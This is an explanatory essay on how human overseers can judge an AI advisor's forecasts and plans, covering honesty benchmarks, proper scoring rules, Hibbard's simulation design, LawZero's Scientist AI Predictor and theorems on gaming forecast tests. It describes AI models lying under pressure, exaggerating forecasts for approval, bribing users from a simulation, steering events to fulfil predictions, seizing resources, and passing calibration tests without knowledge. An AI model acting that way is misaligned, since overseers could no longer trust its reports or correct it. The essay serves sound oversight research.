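# How an AI advisor can establish credibility for its predictions and plans with human overseers

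## What an overseer needs to know before relying on an AI's advice

An AI advisor gives forecasts or recommended plans to an overseer, the person or group who judges the advice and makes the decision. An advisor is credible when the overseer has good reason to rely on it, which requires evidence that it knows its subject and reports what it knows. This evidence is hard to get. People consult an advisor because it may know more than they do, but the same gap in knowledge keeps them from checking its advice.

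Deciding whether to rely on an expert's advice is a problem older than AI. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how laypeople should evaluate experts' testimony and decide which of two rival experts is more credible. *Expertise and public policy*, the Parliament of Australia's guide for legislators, offers a practical answer: people who cannot judge what to believe can still use everyday social judgement to decide whom to believe. It lists five questions. Can I make sense of the arguments? Which experts seem more credible? Who has the numbers on their side? Are there relevant interests or biases? What are the experts' track records?

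Some ways of judging human experts work poorly for an AI. A language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong conclusion, and agreement among ten copies of one model is closer to one expert's opinion than to ten. An AI's interests, if it has any, come from its training, and nobody can look them up in a register. Track records carry over best, though they also raise difficulties.

Suppose a company runs its billing on a twenty-year-old software system. The system works, but few people still understand it, and the engineers have proposed a replacement. The manager who must decide consults an AI advisor that has read all the code of both systems, which no one on the staff has done. The advisor says the new system would probably be running within the year and the old one, if kept, will probably have a serious failure. It recommends the switch, but a bad switch could leave customers unbilled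 for weeks.

The manager can spot-check a few statements about the code. The forecasts are another matter, because they concern events that have not happened yet, and the company will only ever see one side of the comparison. Once it switches, nobody finds out how long the old system would have lasted. (Forecasts of what would happen under a given plan are called conditional forecasts, and scoring them takes special methods.)

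### From a forecast to a recommendation

Researchers debated AI advisors well before anyone could build them, using the name *oracle* for an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. Luke Muehlhauser, working from a draft by Daniel Dewey, published a taxonomy of oracles, which LessWrong's wiki page *Oracle AI* summarises. The taxonomy first separates oracles that pursue goals from those that only compute answers, then sorts the second group by what they compute.

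A *predictor* takes data and returns a probability distribution over future data. Given the logs of the old billing system, it would return the probabilities of various patterns of failure next year. A *question-answerer* takes data and a question, such as whether the new system can handle the load at the end of the month. Dewey and Muehlhauser use the word *advisor* only for a system that answers "what ought we to do?"

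Answering that last question takes more than a forecast. Even if the manager accepts every probability the advisor gives, a second company with the same software and forecasts might rightly decide differently, because a month without billing would bankrupt it, while the first company has cash in the bank. A recommendation therefore depends on a judgment of how bad each outcome would be and a rule for weighing chances against losses. It also depends on which options the advisor considered, and it may have missed one, such as moving a tenth of the customers first. For this reason, the taxonomy rates the advisor as "FAI-complete", meaning as hard to build as a friendly AI, one whose goals fully fit human values.

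The verdict seems right for a system that has to supply the values itself, but it is too strong for most of the advice people want. The manager can name the options, state a criterion (such as the fewest days of failed billing within a fixed budget) and ask which option best meets it. The manager then makes the value judgement, and the advisor mostly has to forecast. The criterion may still omit something the manager would have cared about.

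Asking the advisor to describe the outcome in advance helps with that, but less than one might hope. In *Superintelligence 15* (2014), notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Katja Grace observed that any description of a large and complicated future has to leave most of it out. People will notice a bad detail only if the AI points to it, and the AI will point to it only if it suspects that the detail matters to them. A preview is therefore useful when the AI knows about a feature but is unsure how people would feel about it. If the new billing system drops an obscure report that a regulator requires, and the advisor doesn't know anyone needs it, the preview will look fine.

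*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) is an early discussion of how people might measure an oracle's accuracy. It also considers physical confinement and the psychological weaknesses that an oracle could exploit in its users, and cautiously concludes that oracles are probably safer than AIs free to act. That conclusion is somewhat reassuring about oracles in general, but an overseer can't use it to judge whether a particular answer is a good one to act on.

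### Competence and honesty

An overseer needs to find out whether an advisor could know the answer and whether it reports what it knows. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures this distinction by comparing the truth, the model's belief, and the model's statement. A model is accurate when its belief matches the truth. It lies when it makes a statement that differs from its belief and intends the listener to accept that statement. "Belief" here means only the answer a model gives consistently when nothing presses it to say otherwise.

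The test asks a model about the same fact in two ways. One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for example by asking for a press statement that the truth would undermine. Other prompts ask about the fact neutrally, several times, to establish the model's belief. A second model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program checks whether the claims agree. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 87%) but less honest (−60%).

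Those models are from early 2025 and before, and scores have since changed a lot. In October 2026, honesty scores on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard ranged from about 42% to about 96%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72%, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4 in "thinking" mode, scored 95%. Such a large jump between successive models fits the view of Ren and colleagues that honesty depends more on design choices and fine-tuning than on scale. However, the score is generous because it counts every reply that is not a lie, including evasions and replies where the model has no settled belief. These make up roughly 25–35% of replies.

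The benchmark mostly treats the answer a model gives without pressure as its belief, so a model that gave the same false answer with and without pressure would be counted as honest but mistaken. About a quarter of the leaderboard's cases avoid this problem by putting the relevant facts in the model's instructions, so it is clear what information the model had. The manager can't see what the advisor had to go on, and a consistently dishonest advisor can produce the same report as an ignorant one.

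Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tested whether models acknowledge the limits of their knowledge. They put 3,000 questions to 14 models. The questions concerned invented entities, events after the model's training data stopped, very obscure facts, or figures that the researchers had deleted from a supplied document. Their score rewards a model for declining or hedging, for avoiding flat falsehoods, and for stating a confidence that matches its accuracy when it does answer. Scores ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet. But when the researchers restored the deleted figures, the models reported them correctly 99.2% of the time, and no model made more than five errors in 259 questions.

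Reading a figure off a page is an easy test of competence, and the automatic labelling agreed only moderately with human coders and tended to understate how often models held back. But when the researchers recomputed the scores from a sample that humans had labelled, the same four models scored highest. So near-perfect performance on one task did not show how a model would behave when it had no information to work from.

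An honest advisor isn't necessarily a competent one, either. Claude 3 Haiku, a small, old model, ranked fourth of the 14. It avoided outright falsehoods on 89% of the questions, against 37% for the much newer GPT-5.4-mini, but that doesn't make Claude 3 Haiku a good choice for planning a software migration. Similarly, if the billing advisor had read only the old system's manual, which the engineers stopped updating years ago, it might sincerely but wrongly report that the migration will be simple.

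Honesty and competence overlap in one case. A model that invents an answer may be unaware that it is doing so, which is a failure of self-knowledge, a kind of competence. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. More data helps an advisor that is honest but ignorant, whereas it makes a dishonest advisor's deception better informed.

### Calibration and the Brier score

When an AI gives its advice as probabilities, the overseer can compare them with what happens. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen about as often as it predicts, so that about 70 of every 100 events it forecasts at 70% come true.

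Calibration alone is of little use to an overseer. Suppose 70 of 100 past migrations finished on time. A forecaster that gave every migration a 70% chance would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help a manager tell which ones were likely to run late. Suppose a second forecaster, also perfectly calibrated, gave 60 of the migrations a 90% chance, and 54 of those finished on time. It gave the other 40 a 40% chance, and 16 of those finished on time. A manager who approved only migrations with better than even odds would approve all 100 using the first forecaster's estimates, and 30 would run late. Using the second forecaster's estimates, the manager would approve 60, of which 6 would run late, but would also turn down 16 that would have finished on time.

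The *Brier score* picks up the difference. It is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower is better. The constant forecaster averages 0.21 over the 100 projects and the discriminating one 0.15. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe how such a score splits into parts:

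$$\text{score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Uncertainty measures how hard the events are to forecast and is 0.21 for both forecasters. Miscalibration is zero for both. Discrimination, the credit for telling likely successes from unlikely ones, is zero for the first forecaster and 0.06 for the second. A weather forecaster who announced the long-run frequency of rain every morning would, like the first forecaster, have zero miscalibration and zero discrimination. Even forecasters who know nothing can pass some tests of calibration.

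A good average score is only weak evidence that an advisor predicts rare disasters well. Suppose the true chance that the migration destroys the billing records is 1 in 100 and the advisor reports 1 in 1,000. The manager would care a great deal about that error, but it adds only 0.000081 to the expected Brier score. Waghmare and Ziegel also report, more generally, that for numerical outcomes, under weak conditions, some wrong forecast will score almost exactly as well as the right one while misdescribing the extremes.

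The Brier score has a further property, which is the reason Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950: he wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. Suppose the advisor believes that the new system has probability *q* of being ready on time, and reports *p*. By its own lights, its expected loss is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second term on the right does not depend on the report. The first is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so the advisor minimizes its expected loss by reporting its belief. With a belief of 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 if it reports 0.7 and 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 if it reports 0.9.

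A scoring rule is *proper* if reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. Many natural-looking rules are not strictly proper. If the penalty were the gap between forecast and outcome, rather than its square, an advisor with a belief of 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting it and only 0.30 for claiming certainty. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) notes that marking each forecast simply right or wrong is proper, but not strictly so. Forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9 both count as "yes", so an advisor loses nothing by exaggerating. Şenol and colleagues link the overconfidence of language models to this kind of grading, which penalizes a wrong guess no more than "I don't know".

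A strictly proper rule gives a forecaster only a small incentive to report the probability it believes. It does not make the forecaster better informed, and it works only if the forecaster has nothing else to gain from its report. In the billing case, reporting 0.9 instead of 0.7 worsens the advisor's expected score by 0.04. If training also rewarded the advisor for plans that managers approve, and the higher number raised that reward by more than the equivalent of 0.04, the advisor would do better by exaggerating. The forecast can also change the event, as when engineers who hear that the project will probably run late stop trying to meet the deadline. The calculation above does not cover such cases, because it assumed that *q* stays the same whatever the advisor reports.

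## Advisors built only to report what their observations support

Scoring rules work only on an advisor with nothing else to gain from its report, so some researchers have tried to design such advisors. An advisor of this kind is a function that takes a history of observations and reports what it supports. For the billing company, the history would hold the code, the fault logs and records of other companies' migrations, and the report might be a 70% chance that the new system is ready within the year. The advisor would have no stake in whether the manager approved the switch.

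The credibility of an advisor that computes its reports from past observations depends on how its designers chose the function it uses. If they chose it because its reports fit the evidence, the advisor has no built-in reason to slant them, but if they chose it because its reports pleased managers, it may well have one. Computing reports from observations isn't enough by itself, because a chatbot that flatters its users also computes its replies from its inputs. An overseer who accepts this approach relies on the advisor because of how people built it, even before it has a forecasting record.

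### Hibbard's decision support system

Bill Hibbard's *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* (2012) describes an early version of such an advisor mathematically. The advisor is meant only to show people what a proposed AI would do before anyone lets it act. One part learns a model of the world, and another runs the proposed AI inside that model.

The learner's history *h* is a sequence of actions and observations. Its candidate explanations are computer programs with finite memory and a source of random numbers, and each program *q* assigns a probability P(*h* | *q*) to the observations in *h*. Hibbard's example is a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever anyone does. The observations 1, 0, 1 then have probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. Each program also has a prior probability, ρ(*q*) = 4<sup>−|*q*|</sup>, where |*q*| is its length in bits. The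 learner picks

$$\lambda(h) = \operatorname{argmax}_{q}\; P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q).$$

By Bayes' theorem, this is the most probable program given the history. The prior favours simple explanations by dividing a program's score by four for each extra bit, so a program ten bits longer has to fit the history about a million times better to score as high.

Hibbard states two propositions about the learner. The first is that a finite computation can find λ(*h*) for any finite history. Roughly, this is because a program's score can't exceed its prior. Once the learner has found one program with a positive score, it can ignore every program too long to beat it, and only finitely many remain. The second proposition is that the learner will report λ(*h*) accurately and take no unintended instrumental actions, which are steps that would help with almost any goal, such as acquiring computers or removing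 threats. "Accurately" means only that the report matches λ(*h*), which may still be a poor model of the world.

The learner needs a history that contains actions to learn what actions lead to, but Hibbard does not consider it safe to let the learner act. Instead, many human-level AI agents, independent of the learner and of each other, act as surrogates and talk with people while the learner watches. The learner reports its model after a period set by the designers. The surrogates must already be safe, so the proposal assumes that someone has solved the safety problem for human-level AIs.

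The designers then take a proposed AI, give it a *utility function* (a numerical measure of what it is meant to achieve) and run it in a simulation based on the learned model. At each step, the proposed AI chooses the action it predicts will bring the most utility over time, and the model generates a response at random from the probabilities it has learned. The designers repeat the simulation many times and explore the results on a display that Hibbard compares to Google Earth, with statistics on matters such as human health and wealth. The simulations show the future the proposed AI expects to bring about, and Hibbard doesn't claim that they predict the real one. The display partly answers Katja Grace's worry about previews, because people can explore the results themselves instead of relying on an AI's summary, but they still have to know what to look for.

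Hibbard proposes showing users nothing until the simulation has ended and setting the simulated AI's utility function to zero after that time. Otherwise, the AI might work out that it is in a simulation and use the display to bribe its users, offering to work for them in the real world if they alter the simulation to raise its utility. With both safeguards, by the time anyone reads the offer, accepting it can no longer raise the AI's utility. The utility function must also refer to the simulated world, because an AI with goals in the real world might try to manipulate its users. Setting the utility to zero distorts the AI's behaviour near the end of the simulation, so the designers have to run it past the period they care about.

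Hibbard does not claim that these rules solve the problem completely. For example, two simulations running at once might influence each other through their users. Hibbard thinks the greatest risk is that users will be tempted to modify the system to act in the real world on their behalf. The paper also does not resolve how to compute any of this on a realistic scale.

Another weakness of the learner as a source of forecasts is that its output, λ(*h*), is a single program. Suppose the evidence gives three models of the old billing system probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. The first model implies a 5% chance of a serious failure next year, and the other two imply 50%. The learner would report only the first model, so the manager would see a risk of 5%, whereas the average across all three models, weighted by their probabilities, is 32%.

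### The Scientist AI Predictor

A more recent design does average over rival explanations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the Predictor, the central component of a proposed system called Scientist AI, which the Montreal non-profit LawZero is developing. The Predictor takes a statement, with any relevant context, and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the output is 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. A language model's underlying probabilities, by contrast, are about which words come next. If its training text is full of vendors promising easy migrations, it will give such promises a high probability, whether or not migrations are easy.

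The design tries to separate the two through a step called *contextualization*, which marks each training record as either a fact or a communication act. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven results count as facts. The pipeline stores nearly everything else as a record that someone made a claim, with the source and date. Such a record can be true even when the claim is false, as when the Flat Earth Society's website claimed that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. In the billing case, the error log would be a fact, and the vendor's brochure would become "the vendor claimed in March that migration takes six weeks".

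Whether migration really takes six weeks then becomes a *latent variable*, which the Predictor never observes directly and has to estimate from everything else. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour such underlying facts over imitation because one fact can explain many statements. For example, if migrations of this kind usually overrun, that would explain the late invoices, the engineers' complaints and the careful wording of the press releases.

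The target of training is the Bayesian posterior,

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

which is the probability of statement *y* in context *x*, given a prior *P*₀ over causal models of the world and a fixed dataset *D<sub>n</sub>* of *n* records. The training loss reaches zero only if the Predictor's answer equals the posterior for every question. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly, so a real Predictor would only approximate it.

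A second learned component, the Explainer, helps with the approximation by proposing sets of intermediate statements that bear on the question, such as "the new system has handled a full month-end load". The Predictor estimates how likely these statements are to be true, and the system averages over several sets to reach its answer. The system can also show the statements to the user as an *explanation trace*, so an engineer who knows that the load test never happened could point that out. Although the trace covers only the reasoning that the system puts into words, it is more informative than a justification written afterwards, because the statements are used to calculate the answer and training penalizes inconsistent probabilities.

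### Keeping consequences out of training

An accurate forecaster may still have a reason to steer events. LawZero gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup, who could predict a loss and then throw the game to make the prediction come true. An AI rewarded in training when its live forecasts came true would have a similar incentive.

Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove that incentive. No reward, update or choice between versions may depend on the effects, real or predicted, of the Predictor's released answers. The dataset stays fixed throughout a training run. If the billing company acts on a forecast and someone records the result, that record can be used only in a later run, as ordinary data. The rule excludes training on users' approval and less obvious forms of selection, such as keeping the saved version that made the smallest errors after release.

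The Predictor can still forecast consequences. The manager could ask how likely the project is to finish on time if the engineers hear a forecast of 70%, and the Predictor would model the announcement as one more cause. The surrounding software then searches for a number that would still be correct after people heard it.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the rule. Take any relabelling σ of future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for every future coin toss. Write σ*Q* for the Predictor that answers each question as *Q* answers its relabelled version, and *T*(*Q* → *R*) for the probability that one step of training turns Predictor *Q* into Predictor *R*. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such relabelling,

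$$T(Q \to R) = T(\sigma Q \to \sigma R).$$

A training process that favoured Predictors for causing heads would fail this test, because swapping the labels would change which Predictors it favoured. The exact posterior passes a similar test, because the relabelling changes neither the data nor the prior.

One of the paper's examples shows how much protection this gives. A counter moves up or down by one at each step, and the forecasts influence its movement. A Predictor that treats up and down symmetrically can't pull the counter towards +5 from every starting point, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −5 from the mirror-image positions. But it could pull the counter towards 0, which stays the same when up and down are swapped. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries the situation has. Bengio and colleagues have not worked out exactly how the mathematical condition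 relates to the plain rule about training signals.

### The guardrail and the bound on dangerous Predictors

Some honest answers are dangerous to release. Before an answer is released, the surrounding software, which Bengio and colleagues call the *scaffold*, has the Predictor estimate the probability of a designated harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The scaffold converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set threshold or more. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the user receives only the output "noprediction".

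On this scale, a rise in risk from 0.1% to 0.3% counts almost as much as a rise from 1% to 3%, so the guardrail can react to changes in small risks that would barely change a Brier score. But it assumes that withholding an answer is safe. If the old billing system is about to fail, not answering could be the most harmful response, and Bengio and colleagues accept that such cases need a separate analysis.

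The guardrail also relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so a Predictor that systematically underestimated harm could get past it. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the designated harm by more than a set limit, compared with withholding every answer. Their Theorem 5.26 bounds the chance that training produces one:

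$$\Pr(\text{dangerous at step } t) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Both terms depend on sorting all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss. *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band under random initialization, before training. *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the most that training can multiply that fraction within a band. After training, the dangerous fraction in each band is therefore at most *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>. The overall chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is an average over the bands, so it can't be higher than that. For example, if at most one Predictor in a million were dangerous in any band at the start, and training multiplied the fraction by no more than 100, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one would be at most 1 in 10,000.

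It is hard to show that the product is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm to 100 users might require the Predictor to misjudge 100 critical turns with each user. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

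That number is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. Real errors could easily share a cause. For example, a Predictor that had wrongly learned that users who return every day are benefiting might make all 10,000 errors at once. The paper's appendix acknowledges that the rarity argument can fail if the harmful errors lie in directions that training barely penalizes.

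The argument for a small *C*<sub>bad</sub> is that consequence-invariant training doesn't directly reward danger, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. That is plausible, but the theorem assumes a limit exists without deriving its size, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. Their argument also requires the prior and data to be neutral and the exact posterior to be safe behind the guardrail. That safety isn't automatic, because many individually acceptable answers could add up to a large risk. The result doesn't cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes, deliberate misuse or interactions between several Predictors.

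A simpler result does not require the assumption about *C*<sub>bad</sub>. With unlimited computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and using it becomes as safe as using the posterior. This result does not help in judging a particular Predictor trained with finite computation.

The theorem is more useful for deciding what to test. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many Predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, though finding none would not prove it.

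LawZero has not yet reported such a test. In late November 2026, its research page listed theoretical papers and a study of whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their internal activity, but no trained Predictor. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that it would use computing resources donated by NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first intended use is a guardrail that estimates the risk of other AI systems' actions and blocks those whose risk exceeds a threshold.

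### Objections

An old objection is that an advisor can't seek the truth without having a goal. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) questioned how much safety an oracle design would provide. According to LessWrong's summary of the argument, an oracle must search for a few correct beliefs among a vast number of incorrect ones, so correct belief is its goal. More computing power would help it reach that goal, so it might turn everything outside its box into computers, killing everyone in the process.

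The weak step in the argument is the move from searching to acting. Hibbard's learner searches an enormous number of programs, but it scores them by how well they fit a history that is already complete. Seizing a data centre would not raise any program's score. It might speed up the search, but the scores do not depend on speed.

The objection is stronger against a system that can choose how to improve its answers, for example by deciding which databases to query or which simulations to run. Bengio and colleagues would allow a learned component to choose such tools if it were trained to improve predictions. That component would have something close to the goal Yudkowsky described, and its safety would depend on what the tools could do. The paper leaves the design of such systems for later work.

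Training might also produce a goal that nobody rewarded. Bengio and colleagues argue that a Predictor with a hidden goal would either reveal it in its explanation traces or have to sustain coordinated errors of a kind they consider rare. They concede that beliefs the system can't put into words might not appear in the traces, and finding those would require a way to read its internal activity.

The posterior itself can also be wrong. Suppose most of the migration records come from companies that published them because the migration went well. A Predictor that didn't correct for this would report too high a chance of success, with no intent to mislead. The formal case for accuracy assumes that some candidate model describes the world correctly, that the data become informative enough, and that future events follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones. Even then, the guarantee against overconfidence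 compares the Predictor with the posterior, so it would not detect an overconfident posterior. The manager would still need evidence about how such forecasts turn out.

The design also depends heavily on contextualization, for which Bengio and colleagues give requirements but no algorithm. Some records, such as a vendor's table of test results, might count as either measurements or claims. If the pipeline wrongly marks the table as fact, the Predictor will treat the vendor's figures as true. The design limits this risk by treating doubtful records as claims, but then nearly all the data outside mathematics and science will be claims, and the Predictor might come to interpret "*x* is true" as "respectable sources would assert *x*".

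Bengio and colleagues expect the intended meaning to prevail because it has to fit measurements, translations, paraphrases and contradictions all at once. They treat this as an assumption to test, for example by asking about the same claim both as a fact and as something a person said. The billing company could try this test on claims that its vendors repeat but its own logs contradict.

Someone can also build an agent around a Predictor that has no goals. A short program could generate plans, ask the Predictor how likely each one is to achieve some aim, and carry out the best. LawZero writes that its training produces "neither sycophant nor schemer" but not a saint, and Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees don't prevent such use. A guardrail might stop some harmful plans, but the more plans an agent tries, the more likely the guardrail is to wrongly approve one. If it wrongly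 approved one harmful plan in 1,000 and its errors were independent, an agent that tried 5,000 harmful plans would have a better than 99% chance of getting at least one through.

### What an overseer would have to inspect

An overseer can't tell from the answers alone whether the developers followed this design. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that consequence-invariance is hard to test or certify from a system's outward behaviour. To check this, the billing manager would need an auditor with access to the data, the training records and the software around the Predictor.

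The auditor could check a random sample of training records to see whether the pipeline marked claims as claims, then ask who chose the sources and what they left out. In the training code, the loss should compare the Predictor's probabilities only with what the fixed data support, and questions about harm should carry enough weight. User ratings should not appear anywhere. The auditor should also check that the developers did not start from an ordinary language model, which the full design rules out.

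Records of abandoned training runs matter too. If the developers trained ten Predictors and released the one whose forecasts pilot customers liked best, they would have selected for pleasing forecasts even if the code for each run followed the rules.

The scaffold should be the easiest part to inspect, since it consists of explicit rules for releasing and withholding answers. The auditor would also have to confirm that the company is running the Predictor that the inspected training run produced. The manager can't do any of this personally and has to trust the auditor, but the usual questions about human experts apply to auditors too, including who pays them.

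The design also restricts how a company may use a forecasting record. Keeping whichever version of the Predictor forecast best in live use would be selection by consequences, because a version can do well by making its own forecasts come true. The developers can avoid this by comparing versions on past outcomes that they set aside before training, which no forecast from the Predictor could have affected.

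## What a forecasting record can and cannot prove

A manager who can't audit how developers trained an advisor can still compare its past forecasts with what happened. But economists and statisticians have found that, for many natural tests of such a record, a forecaster that knows the test but nothing about the subject can choose forecasts that pass. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) describes this field of research as "strategic hypothesis testing".

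These results matter even if an AI advisor plans no deception. Developers who keep adjusting an advisor until it passes a test will favour whatever passes, including methods that require no knowledge of billing systems.

### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

The statistician A. P. Dawid proposed the best-known test in 1982. It checks whether a forecaster is calibrated at every probability it uses. Dawid showed that anyone who reports the true probabilities will pass in the long run.

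The calibration test is good at catching honest mistakes. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits' forecasts between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave rosy scenarios a 65% chance, but 15% came true. Pessimists gave bleak scenarios a 70% chance, but 12% came true. These pundits, however, were presumably not choosing their numbers to pass a calibration test.

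To see what a forecaster can do when it is, start with a weaker test, which requires only that the average forecast match the overall frequency of the event. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give a rule that passes it. The forecaster starts at 0.5. From then on, it forecasts 1 if its forecasts so far add up to less than the outcomes, and 0 if they add up to more. Here is the rule applied to six software migrations, where 1 means on time and 0 means late:

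| Migration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Running total of forecasts minus outcomes | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The running total is always −0.5 or +0.5, so after 100 migrations the average forecast will be within 0.005 of the true frequency. The forecasts are still terrible. Their average Brier score is 0.54, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

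This rule would fail the full calibration test, because only two of the four migrations it forecast at 100% finished on time. No fixed rule can pass the full test on every sequence of outcomes. Suppose migrations finish late whenever the rule forecasts 50% or more, and on time whenever it forecasts less. Every forecast value is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that a forecaster can avoid this by choosing its forecasts partly at random. This works because the outcomes can depend on its earlier forecasts but not on a random draw it hasn't made yet.

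One way to use the randomness is to forecast only multiples of 0.1 and keep a tally of (outcome − forecast) for each value. A positive tally means that the event has happened more often than forecast on the occasions when the forecaster used that value. The tally for 0 can never be negative and the tally for 1 can never be positive, so either some value has a tally of exactly zero, and the forecaster uses that value, or there is a positive tally next to a negative one.

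Suppose the tally is +2 for 0.5 and −1 for 0.6. The forecaster says 0.5 with probability 1/3 and 0.6 with probability 2/3. If *y* is the coming outcome, the average of each tally times the change it is about to undergo is

$$\tfrac13 (2)(y-0.5) + \tfrac23(-1)(y-0.6) = \tfrac23 \times 0.1 \approx 0.067.$$

The outcome has cancelled out. The expected growth in the sum of the squared tallies is twice this quantity plus at most 1, so no sequence of outcomes can make the tallies grow quickly. What remains is proportional to the gap between neighbouring forecasts, and the forecaster can shrink it by using a finer grid. The record would look to the manager like a series of sensible, well-calibrated judgements.

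A tester might respond by checking calibration on selected occasions. Suppose the outcomes repeat the pattern 0, 0, 1, 1. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall, and also on the odd-numbered and even-numbered occasions separately. But a 1 always follows two 0s, so a check of those occasions would expose the forecast. Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem, because Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that a single forecasting scheme can satisfy every such check that a computer program could carry out. As Foster and Vohra put it, calibration guarantees only that forecasts will agree with past outcomes in hindsight, not that they will agree with future ones.

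### Sandroni's theorem

*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) showed that a very large class of other tests has the same weakness. Suppose a test gives a verdict of pass or fail after *n* forecasts and is fair to experts, meaning that a forecaster who reports the true probabilities passes with a chance of at least 1 − ε, whatever those probabilities are. Then a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject has a randomised strategy that also passes with a chance of at least 1 − ε, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

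The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an imaginary opponent called Nature.

1. Nature picks a sequence of *n* outcomes. The forecaster picks a forecasting rule, which gives a probability for the next outcome after every possible history. The forecaster wins 1 point if the rule passes and Nature wins if it fails. Both may choose by lottery.
2. Suppose Nature had to reveal its lottery first. The lottery gives each sequence a probability, so the forecaster can work out the chance of each outcome given the ones before it, and report that. These are the true probabilities, so the forecaster passes with a chance of at least 1 − ε.
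3. The minimax theorem says that, in a finite game of this kind, revealing one's lottery first is no disadvantage. If the forecaster can always secure 1 − ε after seeing Nature's lottery, it also has one lottery of its own that secures 1 − ε without seeing Nature's. There are infinitely many forecasting rules, but all that matters about a rule is which of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> sequences it passes on, so the game is finite in effect.
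4. That lottery works against anything Nature does, including picking any single sequence. The forecaster needs to know the test to find it, but does not need to know anything about the world.

Sandroni's proof uses Ky Fan's more general version of the minimax theorem. Foster and Vohra explain the result by noting that randomising gives Nature no extra power. If Nature had a lottery that no forecaster could beat, a forecaster who learned of it could use it to forecast.

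If a test passes 95% of true experts, it can't be relied on to fail an ignorant forecaster more than 5% of the time. Adding a penalty for failure doesn't screen out ignorant forecasters either. Experts with a 5% risk of failing would accept a contract with a penalty of up to 20 times their reward. Olszewski and Sandroni show that an ignorant forecaster who judges the contract by its worst case would also accept it if the reward were only slightly larger.

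The theorem has two practical limits. It proves that a strategy exists but doesn't give a usable procedure, although the procedure for calibration is easy enough to run. It also assumes that the forecaster knows the test, or at least the odds with which the tester will choose each of several tests. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that no single strategy can pass every fair test of the kind they study, so keeping the test secret can help the tester. To hide a test from an AI advisor, the tester would have to keep it out of the advisor's training and make it hard to guess.

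Collecting more data doesn't remove the problem. Sandroni's tester stops after a fixed number of forecasts, but Olszewski and Sandroni let the tester wait as long as necessary before rejecting a forecaster, provided the rejection doesn't depend on forecasts about later periods. An ignorant forecaster can still pass with a probability as close to 1 − ε as it likes. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, lets the tester see an infinite record before giving a verdict. The result covers every test that is a *Borel function* of the next-period forecasts and outcomes, which includes practically any test someone could write down. Shmaya also constructs an exception, but it relies on the axiom of choice, and an overseer couldn't run it.

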